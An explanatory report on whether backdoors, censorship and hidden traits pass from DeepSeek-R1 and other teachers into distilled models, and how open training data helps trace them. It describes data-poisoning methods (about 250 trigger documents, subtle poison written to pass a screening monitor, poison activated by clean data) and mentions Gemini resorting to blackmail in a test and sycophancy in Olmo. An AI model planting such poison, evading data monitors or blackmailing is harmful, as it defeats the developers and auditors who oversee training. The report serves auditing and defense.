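| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

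A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but the effect is usually much smaller without it. Exceptions include one student model with different starting weights and data order, whose preference rose by 61 points. Tang and colleagues also produced the effect while training all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters, which contradicts the claim that it depends on LoRA. Nobody has shown whether this holds for models thousands of times larger.

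Ordinary prose seems to transfer traits between model families better than numbers do. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave teacher models a hidden sentiment. They found that student models from other families picked it up from short answers to everyday questions, even after filtering and paraphrasing. The effect was stronger with open-ended questions than with questions that had few acceptable answers.

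More dangerous behavior than a preference for owls or wolves can pass in the same way when teacher and student share a base model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists acquired part of this backdoor, although the lists contained no women's names and no French. It answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names.

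The form of the data mattered too. For that backdoor, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, which carry more information than the text alone. In another version, the student saw only the text, and the researchers used 4.5 million number lists instead of 90,000. Public collections of R1 traces contain text, so they are a weaker channel for hidden behavior.

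Filtering out visible signs of a trait may therefore not be enough when the models are closely related. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that unsafe habits passed to student models through cleaned records of an agent's work, even at model sizes where the filter kept most of the data. The actions visible in those records suggest that a student that simply copied them would have become more cautious.

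### Did R1's censorship pass to its students?

DeepSeek's six distilled models make it possible to test whether a real trait, R1's censorship, carries over. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (*R1dacted*, 2025) collected questions on Chinese political topics, mostly from Reddit and Twitter. They dropped any that other companies' models classified as harmful and kept only those that R1 censored, which left 10,030 English prompts. R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favorable to China in 97.3% of cases, and refused outright in the rest.

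| Model | Share of the 10,030 prompts censored |
|---|---|
| R1 | 100% (by selection) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4% |
| Four students built on Qwen | 0.26% to 0.30% |
| Two students built on Llama | 0.15% and 0.25% |

The models distilled from R1 showed almost none of its censorship on these prompts. Most of the remaining cases were about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and Naseh and colleagues think DeepSeek may have accidentally included a few censored answers in the distillation data.

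The low figures in *R1dacted* are hard to reconcile with the crawler study by Rager and colleagues, which found that the 70-billion-parameter student refused requests on many topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The wording of the prompts may explain part of the difference, since *R1dacted* used mostly social-media posts and the crawler study used requests that the model had written itself. Neither study tested the other's prompts. The low figures therefore do not show that the students are free of censorship.

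Naseh and colleagues added censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 distillation examples to test how easily censorship in the data would pass to a student model. A Qwen student trained with 10 such answers censored 82% of its responses to 200 new questions about Taiwan, and one trained with 30 censored 95.5%. Scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so they would not have revealed the censorship. The student also began to censor other Chinese topics and sometimes skipped its reasoning on unrelated science questions, which an attentive tester might notice.

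Thirty examples made up about 3% of that dataset. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, and nobody outside the company knows how many were political or how many it would take to have the same effect at that scale. The simplest explanation for the low figures is that the students saw few censored answers to copy. The figures could also be low because subliminal transfer is weak between unrelated models, since R1 was built from V3-Base and its students from Qwen and Llama.

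### A Qwen base model trained on filtered R1 traces

Suppose a company wants R1's reasoning but not its weights. It takes a Qwen base model, has R1 solve mathematics and programming problems, keeps the solutions whose final answers are correct, and trains the Qwen model on them. Open-R1 and many other projects did roughly this.

A backdoor in R1's weights cannot pass directly into the new model, because the company never uses those weights. But the new model inherits anything planted in Qwen's weights, so the company has to trust Alibaba's weights instead of DeepSeek's. The mathematics training data is unlikely to include the trigger, and the experiments on further training suggest that such a backdoor might weaken without disappearing.

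R1 can still pass on whatever it writes into the traces. If a problem contains R1's trigger, the trace might show the planted behavior, and the student would have an example of the two together. The company chooses the problems, so it can leave out dates, organization names and political terms that might serve as triggers. An unknown trigger could still get through, though R1's developer can't be sure that one will.

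Checking final answers misses any behavior that leaves the answer correct, such as faulty reasoning steps. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compares a distilled model with its base on 784 medical questions that both answered correctly. Among the reasoning steps that the judge could classify, 37.5% of the distilled model's were wrong, versus 22.1% of the base model's.

A planted remark that doesn't affect the answer would pass the filter as often as any other text. If R1 put one in every thousandth trace, about 350 would remain in a filtered set of 350,000, which may be too few for a student model to learn the behavior. The smaller model in *SilentCall* never learned the date-triggered backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples. But in a far smaller dataset, 30 were enough to teach a student to censor Taiwan.

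| Behavior | Possible route to the student | Effect of keeping only correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the Qwen base | Qwen's weights | None |
| Backdoor in R1, trigger absent from the problems | Subliminal transfer, probably weak between these models | None |
| Backdoor in R1, trigger present in some problems | Text of the traces | Removes cases where the answer is wrong |
| Insecure programming habits | Code in the traces | Removes only flaws that make a test fail |
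| Political censorship or slant | Answers to political questions, if included | None without agreed correct answers |

Restricting the data to mathematics and contest programming probably protects the student more than the answer check does, because such problems rarely lead R1 to discuss Taiwan or handle passwords. This protection weakens as the company adds general questions. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that models distilled from a reasoning teacher gave stereotyped answers to 10.50% of ordinary prompts, compared with 4.91% for models trained to follow instructions. Some of the difference may come from the teacher, and some may arise because the students did not receive the safety training that the comparison models had.

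Subliminal transfer of a hidden trait could happen more easily if the company trained V3-Base instead of Qwen on the same traces, because teacher and student would then share their starting weights. An auditor could look for a simple trait passed this way by examining how training changed the student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method that needs only the student's LoRA update. For every student that had learned one of six main traits, such as a liking for an animal or a color, the method ranked the right word in the top ten of 12,688 words. Nobody has shown that it can find a backdoor.

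## What do published training data and code let outsiders check?

A company that trains a model on R1's traces can read the traces but not the data used to train R1 or Qwen, so it has to guess from those models' behavior what they learned. With a fully open model, outsiders can search the training data for the cause of a behavior.

### Degrees of openness

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, grades how much developers publish. Its *Openness Index Methodology* gives up to 3 points for each of six items and converts the total, out of 18, to a score out of 100.

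| Item | Requirement for all 3 points |
|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone can download them |
| License for the weights | Commercial use without attribution or other meaningful limits |
| Training data | The developer shares all of it |
| License for the data | Commercial use without attribution or other meaningful limits |
| Description of the method | Full technical details |
| Training code | The whole pipeline, with commercial use allowed |

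In early December 2026, 14 entries tied for first place on Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* with a score of 89. They include versions of Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, Apertus from a group of Swiss public institutions, and K2-V2 from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. All 14 lost the same two points because their data licenses require users to credit the source. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 83 because NVIDIA shares much but not all of its data. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, whose weights are secret, scored 6. By the same definitions, DeepSeek-R1 would earn all six points for its weights and their license, but few of the six for data.

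The European Open Source AI Index, the register that found no code in R1's repository, distinguishes four kinds of data disclosure. A list of sources mainly helps people check whether the developer had the right to use them. The exact mixture is useful for theoretical evaluation, and the filtering method is useful for replication. The fourth kind is the full dataset, the only one in which outsiders could find any planted examples.

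Artificial Analysis gives no separate points for publishing the order of a model's training data, checkpoints or logs, though all three help in tracing a behavior. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of research models from Japan, comes with the data order and 386 full training states, so anyone can regenerate the text used in any training step. The team saved a state every 20 billion tokens but did not publish all of them. If a behavior first appears between two published states saved 20 billion tokens apart, researchers can search about 20 billion tokens instead of trillions.

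Few developers come close to this. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored the documentation of 41 base models and model groups on 24 questions about pretraining. Open-weight models averaged 5.2 and fully open ones 16.1, though some of that gap arises because access to data and code was used both to classify the models and to score them. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 for its early models to 3 for its latest. The developers of all 14 fully open models had published their training code and enough about their data for outsiders to rebuild it, but none met the standard for reporting how much text was in each language or how far the training data overlapped with the test sets.

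### The main fully open models in late 2026

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and updated it to Olmo 3.1 that December. Ai2's *Olmo 3* describes the release as the "entire model flow", and the European Open Source AI Index links to a separate dataset for each stage, from 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining text to the questions for reinforcement learning. According to VentureBeat, Olmo 3.1 Think beat Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B on AIME 2025 and came close to a Google model with 27 billion parameters. It is competitive for its size, but the strongest open-weight models are more than ten times larger. Ai2 has since published training code for larger models, and on November 30, 2026, it released five small ones. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports that the largest, with 2.7 billion parameters, roughly matches SmolLM3, an open model of similar size.

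Apertus is a family of models from the technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne and Switzerland's national supercomputing center. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the second generation, which has models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The project publishes the weights, code, recipes, preference data, checkpoints from each stage of later training, and a charter of the values the model should follow. The smaller model follows instructions better than any model the team compared it with, including open-weight ones. But Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models as a group are still less capable than open-weight models.

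Marin, which began at Stanford, publishes its experiments as well as its models. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) calls it an "open lab". Marin logs the settings, code version and datasets for every step, including restarts and design changes, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). These logs would help an investigator learn why a training run was changed partway through, which they couldn't learn from the finished model. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model is a base model, and a reasoning version was still only planned in December 2025.

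NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra is much larger, with 550 billion parameters. NVIDIA (2026) compares it with six Chinese open-weight models. The table gives the best score among the six on each test.

| Test | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Best Chinese open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 56.4 | 67.2 (Kimi K2.6) |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 70.7 | 76.2 (GLM-5.1) |
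| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 87.0 | 91.0 (Kimi K2.6) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 26.7 | 37.7 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 81.7 | 82.0 (DeepSeek V4 Flash) |
| OmniScience (not making up answers) | 78.7 | 74.4 (MiniMax 2.7) |

A user who switches from the best Chinese model to Nemotron therefore gets a somewhat less capable model, mostly on the hardest tasks, but the loss is far smaller than in switching to a 32-billion-parameter model. In return, the user gets most of the training data.

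No Chinese model is among the top 15 entries of the Openness Index. Chinese universities do have open projects. The European Open Source AI Index features one of them, YuLan-Mini from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in Beijing, alongside Apertus. But YuLan-Mini has 2.4 billion parameters, which makes it too small to substitute for R1.

### Searching the training text

The most direct use of a published corpus is to search it. CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote weaker code for customers in Tibet. If it had found this in Olmo, whose training data is published, researchers could have found every program in the data that mentions Tibet and checked whether those programs were worse than the rest. Someone who suspects that a phrase is a trigger can read every document that contains it.

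Ai2's tracing tool, OLMoTrace, uses a suffix array because searching trillions of tokens from start to finish for each query would take far too long. This index lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there, so all the occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. A program finds them by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. For 5.5 trillion tokens, this takes about 43 halvings, because 2⁴³ is about 8.8 trillion.

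OLMoTrace starts from a model's answer and works backward:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the stretches that are least likely to match by accident.
3. It retrieves training documents that contain them and shows them beside the answer.

For the second step it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in the stretch:

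P = f(t₁) × f(t₂) × … × f(tₙ)

Here f(t) is the fraction of tokens in the corpus that are t. Long stretches of text with rare words get the lowest values and rank highest, so a distinctive sentence about a person comes before "on the other hand".

A match proves that the words were in the data, but not that the model got its answer from that document, since the same fact may appear in many others in different words. The method also can't trace a slant the model learned from many pages that share no wording. To measure that kind of influence, researchers have to compare types of text. A Georgia Tech team did this with Olmo and found that dialogue and writing about personal relationships contributed disproportionately to its social reasoning, according to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*.

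### From a behavior to the examples that taught it

Researchers can use published checkpoints to find when a behavior appeared during training. Ai2 published 1,707 of them for the five Olmicro models, or about 340 per model. If a behavior persists once the model has learned it, a researcher can find the interval in which it began with about nine tests, by testing the middle checkpoint, discarding half of the run and repeating. The researcher must know how to elicit the behavior, so this method works for a political refusal but not for a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

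Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, examined Olmo's preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. This stage made Olmo more capable in general but also more willing to help with harmful requests, for example when the user presented them as fiction. According to Ai2, Goodfire traced part of this added willingness to individual pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one declined. Goodfire then altered the data and measured whether the problem shrank.

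Goodfire's search of the data also found changes that nobody had thought to test for. One cluster of examples made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. The paper on this work, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), also reports using the same approach on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Olmo's preference data. The trained model added more hyperlinks to an answer about a sensitive workplace problem, and it went along with a user's speculative physics instead of correcting it. None of these behaviors is dangerous, but a fixed list of test questions would have missed them.

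Researchers using the same dataset have not been able to explain why Olmo 3 became more sycophantic during preference training, meaning that it more often abandoned an answer when a user simply told it that it was wrong. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes two attempts to find the cause. In one, the researchers had a language model label sycophantic replies. In the other, they removed 30,000 preference pairs that a probe of the model's internal activity had picked out. Neither attempt located the source, and removing the pairs reduced the sycophancy only slightly.

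The usual formula for preference training suggests why reading the examples may not be enough. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

where π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability before this stage, β is a setting and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two answers matters. If the preferred answers are on average slightly more accommodating than the rejected ones, the model can learn to accommodate users even though no single answer looks sycophantic. This is still a hypothesis, but it means that an auditor has to look at contrasts across hundreds of thousands of pairs as well as at the pairs themselves.

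### Tulu 3 as an answer key

Outsiders can also use published data to estimate how well an auditing method works on models whose data is secret. Rager and colleagues did this with Tulu 3. Ai2 had trained the model to decline 36 kinds of request and published the training examples. The researchers' crawler for forbidden topics found 30 of the 36 (31 according to the abstract).

The crawler found all 16 topics connected with harm, such as malicious uses, privacy and misinformation. It missed six other topics. Four concerned requests to treat the model as a person, for instance by sharing a dream or asking what it would recommend. The other two were questions that nobody can answer and requests for a certain style or length. The crawler therefore seems good at finding forbidden subjects but weaker at finding refusals that depend on how a request is phrased. Chinese political censorship is mostly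 about subjects, which gives some reason to trust the results on R1's distilled model.

The answer key also helped the researchers improve the crawler. An early version asked the model for an opinion on each topic, which revealed refusals about fraud but missed all those that depend on phrasing. The researchers then had the model write realistic requests instead. Without an answer key, as with DeepSeek's model, they could not have known that the first version missed anything.

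Even this answer key is incomplete, because Tulu 3 is fine-tuned from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and Meta has not published Llama's training data. The list of 36 would not include any refusals that Tulu 3 inherited from Llama.

### What a "full" release leaves out

On the model page for Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA says it releases its final pretraining and post-training data with the model, but it also lists 14 private datasets. Five of these, including a translation archive and programming problems from HackerRank, belong to other companies. The other nine are NVIDIA's own, and several are for reinforcement learning on programming tasks. NVIDIA also bought some data from vendors. For much of its human-written code, it publishes references to files on GitHub instead of the files themselves, and a reference stops working if the owner deletes or changes the file. Outsiders need NVIDIA's approval to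 download the code, mathematics and multilingual data.

Reinforcement learning leaves a further gap. NVIDIA publishes many of its environments, the programs that set a task and score the result. But an outsider with only these programs would have to rerun the training to get answers like those the model learned from.

The largest gap in what outsiders can check is probably text generated by other models. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B produced two of Nemotron's pretraining datasets from web pages, one of them together with a Mistral model. The two datasets contain 806 billion tokens in total, about 5% of all the tokens NVIDIA lists. DeepSeek-R1 generated another 40 billion tokens from mathematics problems. One smaller dataset starts from Open-R1's OpenR1-Math-220k. Anyone can read the published part of this text, but nobody outside Alibaba and DeepSeek can read the data used to train Qwen3-30B-A3B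 and DeepSeek-R1.

Olmo relies on Chinese models as well. Ai2's model page, *Olmo 3 32B Think DPO*, lists two families of datasets, Dolma 3 for pretraining and Dolci for the later stages. For most of the preference pairs in Dolci, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B generated the preferred answer and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B generated the rejected one. The reasoning examples come partly from OpenThoughts3, according to *Olmo 3* in Interconnects, a newsletter by a member of the Olmo team. Another Alibaba model, QwQ-32B, generated the answers in that collection. A company that picks Olmo to avoid Chinese models is therefore still using a model trained partly on their outputs.

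When NVIDIA audited its synthetic data, it found that some teacher models had written reasoning and answers that favored particular political entities or promoted "nationalistic narratives". NVIDIA does not name the models. It removed the examples by searching for keywords and text patterns, which works for open propaganda but cannot catch a slant that avoids the keywords.

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that filtering fine-tuning data reliably removes unwanted behavior. At Google DeepMind, Engels and Nanda compared the fine-tuning of Gemini with that of Olmo to find out why Gemini sometimes got confused about the date or resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Much of the cause was the teacher model that wrote the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with a different teacher's removed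 the behavior, but deleting the prompts did not. Engels and Nanda do not know which features of the text cause the behavior. An auditor may therefore learn as much from knowing which model wrote a dataset as from the dataset itself.

### Why developers keep their data private

Large developers have become more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the worst areas. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2025 edition introduced new questions and graded some companies for the first time.

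Copyright is one reason companies withhold their training data. Publishing a dataset gives authors and publishers evidence for a lawsuit, a risk that Rager and colleagues mention alongside the data's competitive value. The Apertus project addresses this by training only on openly available data and excluding material with restrictive licenses. If a website now opts out of crawling, the project also removes pages it collected before the opt-out. These rules make publication much easier, but they can't settle every dispute, since a license for a collection doesn't necessarily cover each page in it. They also reduce the supply of text, which may partly explain why fully open models trail.

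Privacy is harder to reconcile with openness because web pages contain names, addresses and medical details, and republishing the pages makes these details easier to find. The Swiss team removed personal information from the training data for the first Apertus models and used a training method that made them less likely to memorize passages. But automatic removal misses some cases, and nobody can recall a dataset once others have copied it.

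The competitive argument against publishing training data is the hardest to answer. How a developer selects and cleans its data may be its main advantage, and rivals could copy published data in a week. Ai2 and the Swiss institutions have no such business to protect, and NVIDIA gains when other companies train more models on its chips. DeepSeek and Alibaba give their weights away, so their data may be the most valuable thing they have left. Outsiders can't easily recover that data from the weights. *WildTrace* (2026) tested a method for telling whether a given pair of answers was in Olmo 3's preference data. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the method recognized at most 6.3% of the pairs that were in the data, which is barely better than guessing.

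### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content since August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then, such as R1, have until August 2027. Developers who release a model under an open-source license are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties but must still publish the summary. California has required a high-level description of training datasets since January 2026.

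The European Commission provides a template for the summary. Developers state the amount of data in broad ranges, name the large public datasets they used and describe their other sources, including synthetic data. For web pages they collected themselves, they list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of text, though small companies can list fewer. They also explain how they respected copyright. The Swiss team followed the template for the first version of Apertus, but the release also includes the training data, and the summary is its least informative part.

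Such a summary helps a publisher find out whether a company copied its website. It could also hint at a broad slant, for example if state news sites ranked high among the domains, or if most of the synthetic text came from one country's models. It could not reveal a backdoor. If an attacker placed 1,000 poisoned pages of 1,000 tokens each in a corpus of 14.8 trillion tokens, the pages would make up less than one ten-millionth of the text, and an obscure site that hosted them would probably not be on the list of domains. A popular site would be listed with or without the poisoned pages. A developer that planted the examples itself could truthfully report them as synthetic data.

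## Could planted behavior hide in data that anyone can read?

If a developer publishes all the documents it used to train a model, anyone who distrusts the model can read them. Whether readers would find a planted behavior depends on how much text it takes to plant one and what that text looks like.

### About 250 documents

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from random weights, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random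 tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the phrase.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned a Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

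Anthropic, which took part in the study, considers it unclear whether the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor holds for larger models or for more complex behaviors such as writing faulty code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

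The share of poisoned examples can matter more than their number. When Draganov and colleagues hid a sentiment in everyday answers, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000.

### Reading a trillion tokens at random

In a corpus of a trillion tokens, 420,000 poisoned tokens make up 0.000042% of the text, or one token in 2.4 million. Someone who reads documents at random will come across one of the 250 about once in every

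10¹² / 250 = 4 billion tokens

That takes about 30 years at 250 tokens a minute without sleep. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document, someone would have to read about 12 billion tokens, which would take 91 years. A thousand people working eight-hour days could read that much in 100 days, so a large organization could find a poisoned document if its readers recognized it.

Language models read much faster than people. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports a cost of $500 for having a language model judge 378,000 pairs of answers. If ordinary documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, a trillion tokens is roughly 600 million documents, and judging them all at the same price per item would cost about $800,000. A large developer can afford that. But if the model wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand, it would raise 600,000 false alarms. Even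 if it also caught all 250 poisoned documents, people would have to check about 2,400 flagged documents for every poisoned one.

### Poison that looks like ordinary text

An attacker can use text that looks harmless instead of gibberish, which readers would easily recognize. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, had one of Anthropic's Claude models write training data for a small research model. The data had to make that model misaligned and pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen its own training data. Claude could practice against the monitor, and it succeeded after enough attempts.

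The researchers designed this test to favor the attacker, and Anthropic has other defenses besides the monitor. An outsider trying to poison a closed lab's data usually can't practice against the lab's filters. But a fully open developer publishes its filtering code, so an attacker could test poisoned pages against it before posting them.

Draganov and colleagues told a language model exactly how their poison worked, but it still could not filter out enough to stop the attack. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test in which the defender lacked this information and the poison was meant to extract private data from a model that many parties help to train. The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless mathematics examples, then tried a language-model judge and three programs that look for unusual text. Most versions of these filters found none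 of the poison, and the best found fewer than half of the poisoned examples.

### When clean data makes poison work

Poisoned examples can also be harmless until they are combined with clean ones. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, so any effect had to come through subliminal learning. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, written for users with other names or no name, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

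Clarke and colleagues think the clean lists remove an ambiguity. Every poisoned example contains both a number task and the name Michael, so either could be the reason for the German influence. Training mostly attaches it to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without the influence, and that leaves the name. The researchers express this in a simple formula:

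L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here L is the share of the planted trait that the model shows when someone mentions Michael, and n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to change the model's response to the task and to the name, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean lists of the same kind raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated text leaves it at 0.03.

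The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. In another experiment, Michael asked for the name of a bird in 600 training examples, and the answers were obsolete names from an 1838 book. The trained model then answered Michael's general questions like someone from the 19th century 8.1% of the time. After the researchers added 20,000 examples with bird names still in use, it did so 71.9% of the time. A reviewer could read all 20,600 examples and see only questions about birds and their names.

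A more harmful version had a weaker effect. The researchers trained the model on examples of cheating on small tasks, each with an instruction to care only about passing the grading program. With that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and adding clean examples raised this to 15.7%. With an ordinary instruction, the rate stayed close to the untrained model's.

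Auditors therefore can't clear a suspicious batch of data by training a model on that batch alone. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned only two small language models, mostly with LoRA adapters, so nobody knows whether the same thing happens in pretraining. When they removed the names from the number lists, the German disappeared in all nine versions they tried. This suggests that developers could defend against planted behavior by stripping out templates or tags that distinguish one source of data from another, though the researchers have not tested this.

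### What filtering achieves

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text before the developer inspects the data and the model. An imperfect filter can also be enough to stop an attack. In the gibberish experiments, 250 documents worked and 100 did not, so a filter that caught 60% of the 250 would have stopped the attack. The attacker could get past that filter by planting 625 documents, which is more work but hardly prohibitive.

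False alarms matter less to a developer than to an outside auditor. A developer that throws away 600,000 innocent documents out of 600 million loses a thousandth of its text, but an auditor who wants to show that somebody planted a behavior has to search the same 600,000 documents for evidence.

Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, stops an attacker who posts one page 250 times. It probably would not have stopped Souly and colleagues' attack, since each of their documents had a different opening and different gibberish. A filter that measures how predictable text is would have been more likely to stop it.

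Developers can also restrict their sources, but attackers can alter text even on reputable sites. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens taken from Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, the dataset behind Ai2's first Olmo models. In a trillion-token corpus, 0.27% is 2.7 billion tokens, more than 6,000 times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed.

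Developers can filter fine-tuning data much more strictly. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on only the 5% of a public dataset that a filter rated safest. The model was as capable as one trained on the full dataset and scored substantially lower for harmful character. Discarding 95% of the examples would remove most of any rare poison even if the filter chose at random. Developers couldn't discard this much in pretraining, where models need as much text as they can get.

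### Tracing a behavior that someone has noticed

Open data helps most after somebody has seen the model misbehave. If a user discovers that a certain phrase makes a model write gibberish, an index like OLMoTrace's can quickly find every training document that contains the phrase.

When a behavior has no distinctive wording, investigators can use data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to it. Goodfire did this with an Olmo 2 model that had learned to comply with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity for complying and refusing answers and took the average difference, b. For each of the 378,000 pairs in the preference data, they computed the corresponding difference d between the preferred and the rejected answer. They then ranked the pairs by how closely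 the two directions agreed:

score = (b · d) / (|b| |d|)

Goodfire removed the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs and retrained the model, which reduced harmful answers by 63%. Excluding retraining, the ranking cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language-model judge, both of which reduced the behavior less. Twenty language models had generated the answers in the dataset, and removing everything from the four worst reduced harmful answers by 84%.

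In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee tested attribution methods on a problem whose cause they knew. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misaligned on other subjects too, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then used each method to select 6,000 examples to remove, and retrained the model.

| How the 6,000 examples were chosen | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
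|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Gradients | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Internal activity | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Trained probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

This was an easy case for the judge, because half the dataset was openly bad advice. Rosser and Lee had far less success with behaviors that Olmo 3 had picked up from its real fine-tuning data. For example, the model tended to tell users that their feelings were valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the training examples contained words to that effect, but removing the 10% of examples that each method identified as responsible made no difference. Removing data also failed to change the model's political lean or its habit of presenting both sides, and both appeared even when the researchers trained the model only on programming problems. The only behavior they could reliably reduce by removing data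 was refusing harmful requests.

Rosser and Lee suspect that Olmo had already learned most of these habits in an earlier stage of training, and that fine-tuning only brought them out. They used a 1% sample of the fine-tuning data and trained LoRA adapters, so full training may give different results. A backdoor that depends on a few hundred specific examples should be easier to remove than a general habit, but a political slant spread thinly across a corpus may be as hard to trace as the remark about feelings.

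Investigators sometimes get their first clue from the weights. Zhong and Raghunathan found that fine-tuning had changed an Olmo model's weights in a few directions related to Midjourney, an image generator. They then looked in the public training data and found Midjourney content in about one in a thousand examples. Political content was at least 17 times as common but produced no such direction. A subject's frequency in the data is therefore a poor guide to how strongly it affected the model.

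The most direct way to test a suspect data source is to retrain the model without it and see whether the behavior disappears. This is cheap for fine-tuning, but pretraining a 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly 700,000 hours on an H100 chip, or nearly $2 million for each source tested, at the $2.50 an hour that Goodfire assumes.

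The test can also point to the wrong source. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, removing either the 100,000 clean lists or the poisoned ones would have made the German disappear. An investigator who removed the clean lists first could have blamed whoever supplied them.

### Will anyone notice?

All of these tracing methods need a behavior to start from. Some newer tools search for problems that nobody has reported. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used the preference data alone to predict how training on it would change the values Olmo 3 expresses. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes, but they still had to decide which values to measure.

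The method that found the pond fan fiction in Olmo's preference data needs no such choice. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a test in which researchers planted mentions of goblins in some of the answers. The trained model then brought up goblins in about half of its responses, whatever the subject. The method identified the goblin data and removed the effect. Goodfire sells this tool. Users would soon have noticed the goblins without it, but a backdoor that affects one prompt in a billion is much harder to find, and the company has not reported finding one.

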